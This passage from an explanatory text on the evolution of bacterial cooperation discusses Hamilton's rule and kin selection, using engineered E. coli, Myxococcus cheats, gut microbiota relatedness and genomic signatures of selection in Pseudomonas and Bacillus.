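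dos Santos and colleagues examined this idea with their linear model. In the earlier group of five, a helper loses 0.4 and its co-players gain 2.4, so r must exceed 1/6. If every defector also loses a private trait worth 0.3, switching to helping costs only 0.1 overall, and r need only exceed 1/24. If the private trait is worth more than 0.4, helping spreads even among strangers.

But the same link could also preserve a useless or harmful trait, and it works only if mutation cannot break it. When dos Santos and colleagues let the link evolve in their simulations, mutants appeared that kept the private trait but stopped helping. Helping then evolved only where Hamilton's rule already favoured it. *P. aeruginosa* has done much the same in the laboratory, where changes in gene regulation let it keep a private trait but stop making the public good. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum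 Sensing Controls Private Goods*, likewise argue that any protection against cheats is a by-product, and that bacteria control private traits by quorum sensing for other reasons.

A link could still slow the loss of helping until the right mutation appears. The link may therefore have made the mutant less successful in the mouse experiment, but it does not explain why the outcome changed with relatedness.

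Gene transfer between cells is another possible explanation for bacterial cooperation. Bacteria can pass plasmids, small rings of DNA, to their neighbours, and a plasmid with a gene for a public good could turn a non-producer into a producer. If this were a major reason for cooperation, plasmids should carry more than their share of cooperative genes. *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids* (2024) found that they do not. Gene transfer may still matter for particular traits, but it does not seem to be a general alternative to kin selection.

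### Hamilton's rule in engineered *E. coli*

Researchers can rarely adjust the costs and benefits of natural public goods separately. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*, therefore used engineered *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a signal molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in every cell it reaches, including non-producers. The researchers could vary both the cost, which was how much production slowed growth, and the benefit, which was how much the molecule improved growth in the presence of the antibiotic.

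Growth did not rise in proportion to the amount of the molecule, and Chuang and colleagues concluded that this limits how well Hamilton's rule predicts selection. The reason is easiest to see with two random founders per tube, so that r is 1/2 at every frequency. Suppose the molecule gives each cell 1 extra offspring if one founder is a producer, and 1.2 if both are. If p is the share of producers in the population and c is their cost, producers leave more offspring than non-producers when

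1 − 0.8p > c.

Production is therefore favoured at a cost of up to 1 when producers are rare, but only up to 0.2 when they are common. If the cost is 0.5, producers increase until they make up 62.5 per cent of the population, even though relatedness stays constant. As in the two-player game with a bonus, a benefit measured at one frequency can give the wrong prediction at another.

The researchers engineered the difference between the strains, so they had more control over cost and benefit than in experiments with poorly characterised mutants. The experiment tests how the rule works when we know the interaction, but it cannot show whether kin selection produced cooperation in wild bacteria.

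### *Myxococcus* and effects that do not add up

When starved, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into mounds called fruiting bodies. Some cells become hardy spores, while many of the others die. Certain mutants, called cheats, form few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells. In 2010, Jeff Smith, David Van Dyken and Peter Zee used cheats to measure how each strain's success depends on the make-up of its group.

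They first extended Hamilton's rule to strong selection and non-additive effects. The extended rule replaces the single product of benefit and relatedness with a series of terms that describe how fitness changes with the share of cooperators in a group, the square of that share, and so on. Each benefit has its own measure of how cooperators are distributed among groups, and further terms apply when a cell's own behaviour changes what it gains from its neighbours. They then took the costs and benefits from the measurements.

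The extra terms made cooperation very resistant to cheats, and selection depended on finer details of how groups were composed rather than on pairwise relatedness.

Kinship still matters, but through the higher-order relatedness that also decided the outcome in groups of three, such as how often a whole group descends from one clone. To predict evolution in the soil, one would also need to know how natural groups form, which laboratory mixtures cannot show.

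*Myxococcus* also cooperates in several ways at once. Its cells hunt other microbes together, and Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, argues that biologists cannot yet explain how this hunting survives the spread of cells that cheat during spore formation. Khan suggests that biologists may be modelling the problem with the wrong game, and that simple models ignore the ecological and genetic setting.

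Restarting cultures from a few cells keeps relatedness high. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026) notes that most experiments using this method followed only one or a few social traits in microbes that have several. Evidence that high relatedness preserves one trait therefore does not show that it preserves the others.

### Cooperative genes in the human gut

If relatedness matters widely, species with more closely related neighbours should have more genes for cooperation. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, tested this with DNA from the stool of 239 healthy people, which they used to estimate relatedness for 101 bacterial species.

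They compared cells from the same person with cells from the whole set of people. If S_h is the share of DNA sites at which two cells of a species from one host match, and S is the same share for two cells drawn from all hosts, then

r = (S_h − S)/(1 − S).

If cells match at 99.8 per cent of sites within a host and 99 per cent overall, their relatedness (r) is 0.8. Average relatedness ranged from 0.12 to 0.93 across the species and was above 0.5 in more than 90 per cent of them.

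Simonet and McNally then counted genes in six categories of cooperation. Their statistical model accounted for genome size and for the tendency of closely related species to have similar genes. The table shows the predicted number of genes at the highest relatedness divided by the number at the lowest, calculated from their estimates.

| Category | Ratio of gene numbers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
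| Secreted products | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Siderophores | 3.5 | 1.4 to 9.5 |
| Biofilms | 2.4 | 1.05 to 5.5 |
| Antibiotic breakdown | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Secretion systems | 1.5 | 0.2 to 12 |
| Quorum sensing | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| All six combined | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

The first three effects are statistically significant. The next three are not, but their intervals are wide enough to include both no effect and a large one.

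A species' way of life might affect both relatedness and cooperation, so Simonet and McNally added two variables to their analysis. These were genes for forming spores, which help bacteria travel between hosts, and how common the species was in the gut. Spore-forming species had lower relatedness, as expected if migration mixes strains. More common species had higher relatedness, although larger groups are usually predicted to have lower relatedness. This may be because a few strains multiply rapidly when a species becomes common. Including both variables hardly changed the combined effect of relatedness on cooperation. The number of cooperative genes did not help to predict relatedness, which is some evidence against cooperation causing higher relatedness.

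The result is a correlation, and other differences between species could contribute to it. The researchers counted genes and did not measure how much the bacteria secreted or how secretion affected their fitness. Their siderophore category also included genes for using siderophores, which non-producers need too. They assumed that bacteria share benefits across the whole gut and compete across all hosts. If cells mostly help closer neighbours, relatedness is higher than they estimated. If strains compete mainly within one gut, scaled relatedness κ is lower than r. The study supports a broad effect of relatedness but does not test whether rb exceeds c in any of the species.

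### Traces of selection in wild genomes

Kin selection may also affect genetic variation within a species. A mutation in a gene for a private trait affects every cell that carries it, whereas a mutation in a gene for a public good mostly affects neighbours, only some of which carry the mutation. When relatedness is below 1, selection is therefore weaker on public-goods genes than on private-trait genes, so harmful mutations persist more often and useful ones are less likely to spread. Public-goods genes should vary more within the species (higher polymorphism) and differ more from those of distant relatives (higher divergence).

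Belcher, Dewar and colleagues (2022), in *Kin selection for cooperation in natural bacterial populations*, looked for this pattern in 41 genomes of *P. aeruginosa* from the environment. Selection is also weaker on genes that cells rarely use, so the researchers mainly compared genes that quorum sensing controls, because cells use these genes at similar rates. The cooperative group included a gene for an enzyme that digests protein outside the cell, and the private group included a gene for an enzyme that digests a nutrient inside it.

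The cooperative genes had higher polymorphism and higher divergence. Average values followed the same pattern in five further comparisons, including one between genes for making pyoverdine and genes for taking it up. Across the whole genome, genes for proteins released outside the cell made up 1.6 per cent of genes whose protein location was known, but 3.3 per cent of those with an obviously damaging mutation. Belcher and colleagues found similar patterns in 41 genomes from patients.

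*SOCfinder* (2023), which presents a tool for identifying social genes, explains why it helps to measure both polymorphism and divergence. Selection that favours rare cheats preserves several variants and so raises polymorphism, whereas an arms race between cheats and cooperators drives rapid change and so raises divergence. Only weaker selection should raise both. Belcher and colleagues found no sign that an advantage to rare cheats, an arms race, or differences in gene length or gene transfer explained their results.

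In their model, polymorphism in cooperative genes is 1/r times that in private genes. From the difference they observed, they estimated r at 0.84, which corresponds to about 19 per cent more polymorphism in cooperative genes. This method doesn't require knowing how far a secreted molecule travels, because selection has already responded to the average relatedness of the cells that benefited. But the estimate assumes that mutations in the two groups of genes would have equally strong effects if relatedness were 1. If secreted enzymes matter less to a cell's success than internal ones, selection on their genes would be weaker even if relatedness were 1, and the true r would be higher than the estimate.

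The type of variation also leaves some doubt. Cooperative genes had more changes that alter a protein, but also more that leave it the same, and the ratio of the two did not differ significantly from that in private genes. Weaker selection on proteins would normally affect the first type more. Belcher and colleagues argue that changes of the second type can also affect fitness in bacteria, and there is experimental evidence that some do. But a higher mutation rate in cooperative genes could produce much of the same pattern.

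Belcher, Dewar and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of kin selection in a natural population*, repeated the approach with *Bacillus subtilis* and again found more polymorphism, divergence and harmful mutations in cooperative genes. They estimated a relatedness of 0.79. Finding the same pattern again makes it less likely to be an accident of one species' history, but both relatedness estimates depend on the same assumption about the strength of selection.

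*How social is social resistance?* (2026) applies this evidence to antibiotic resistance. Some resistance enzymes destroy or alter the drug and so can protect neighbouring cells, whereas pumps only move it out of the cell that has them. Genes for the enzymes vary more than genes for the pumps, as expected if part of the enzymes' benefit goes to relatives. Experiments that vary the number of founding strains could test this more directly by showing whether enzyme-producing cells lose their advantage when relatedness falls.
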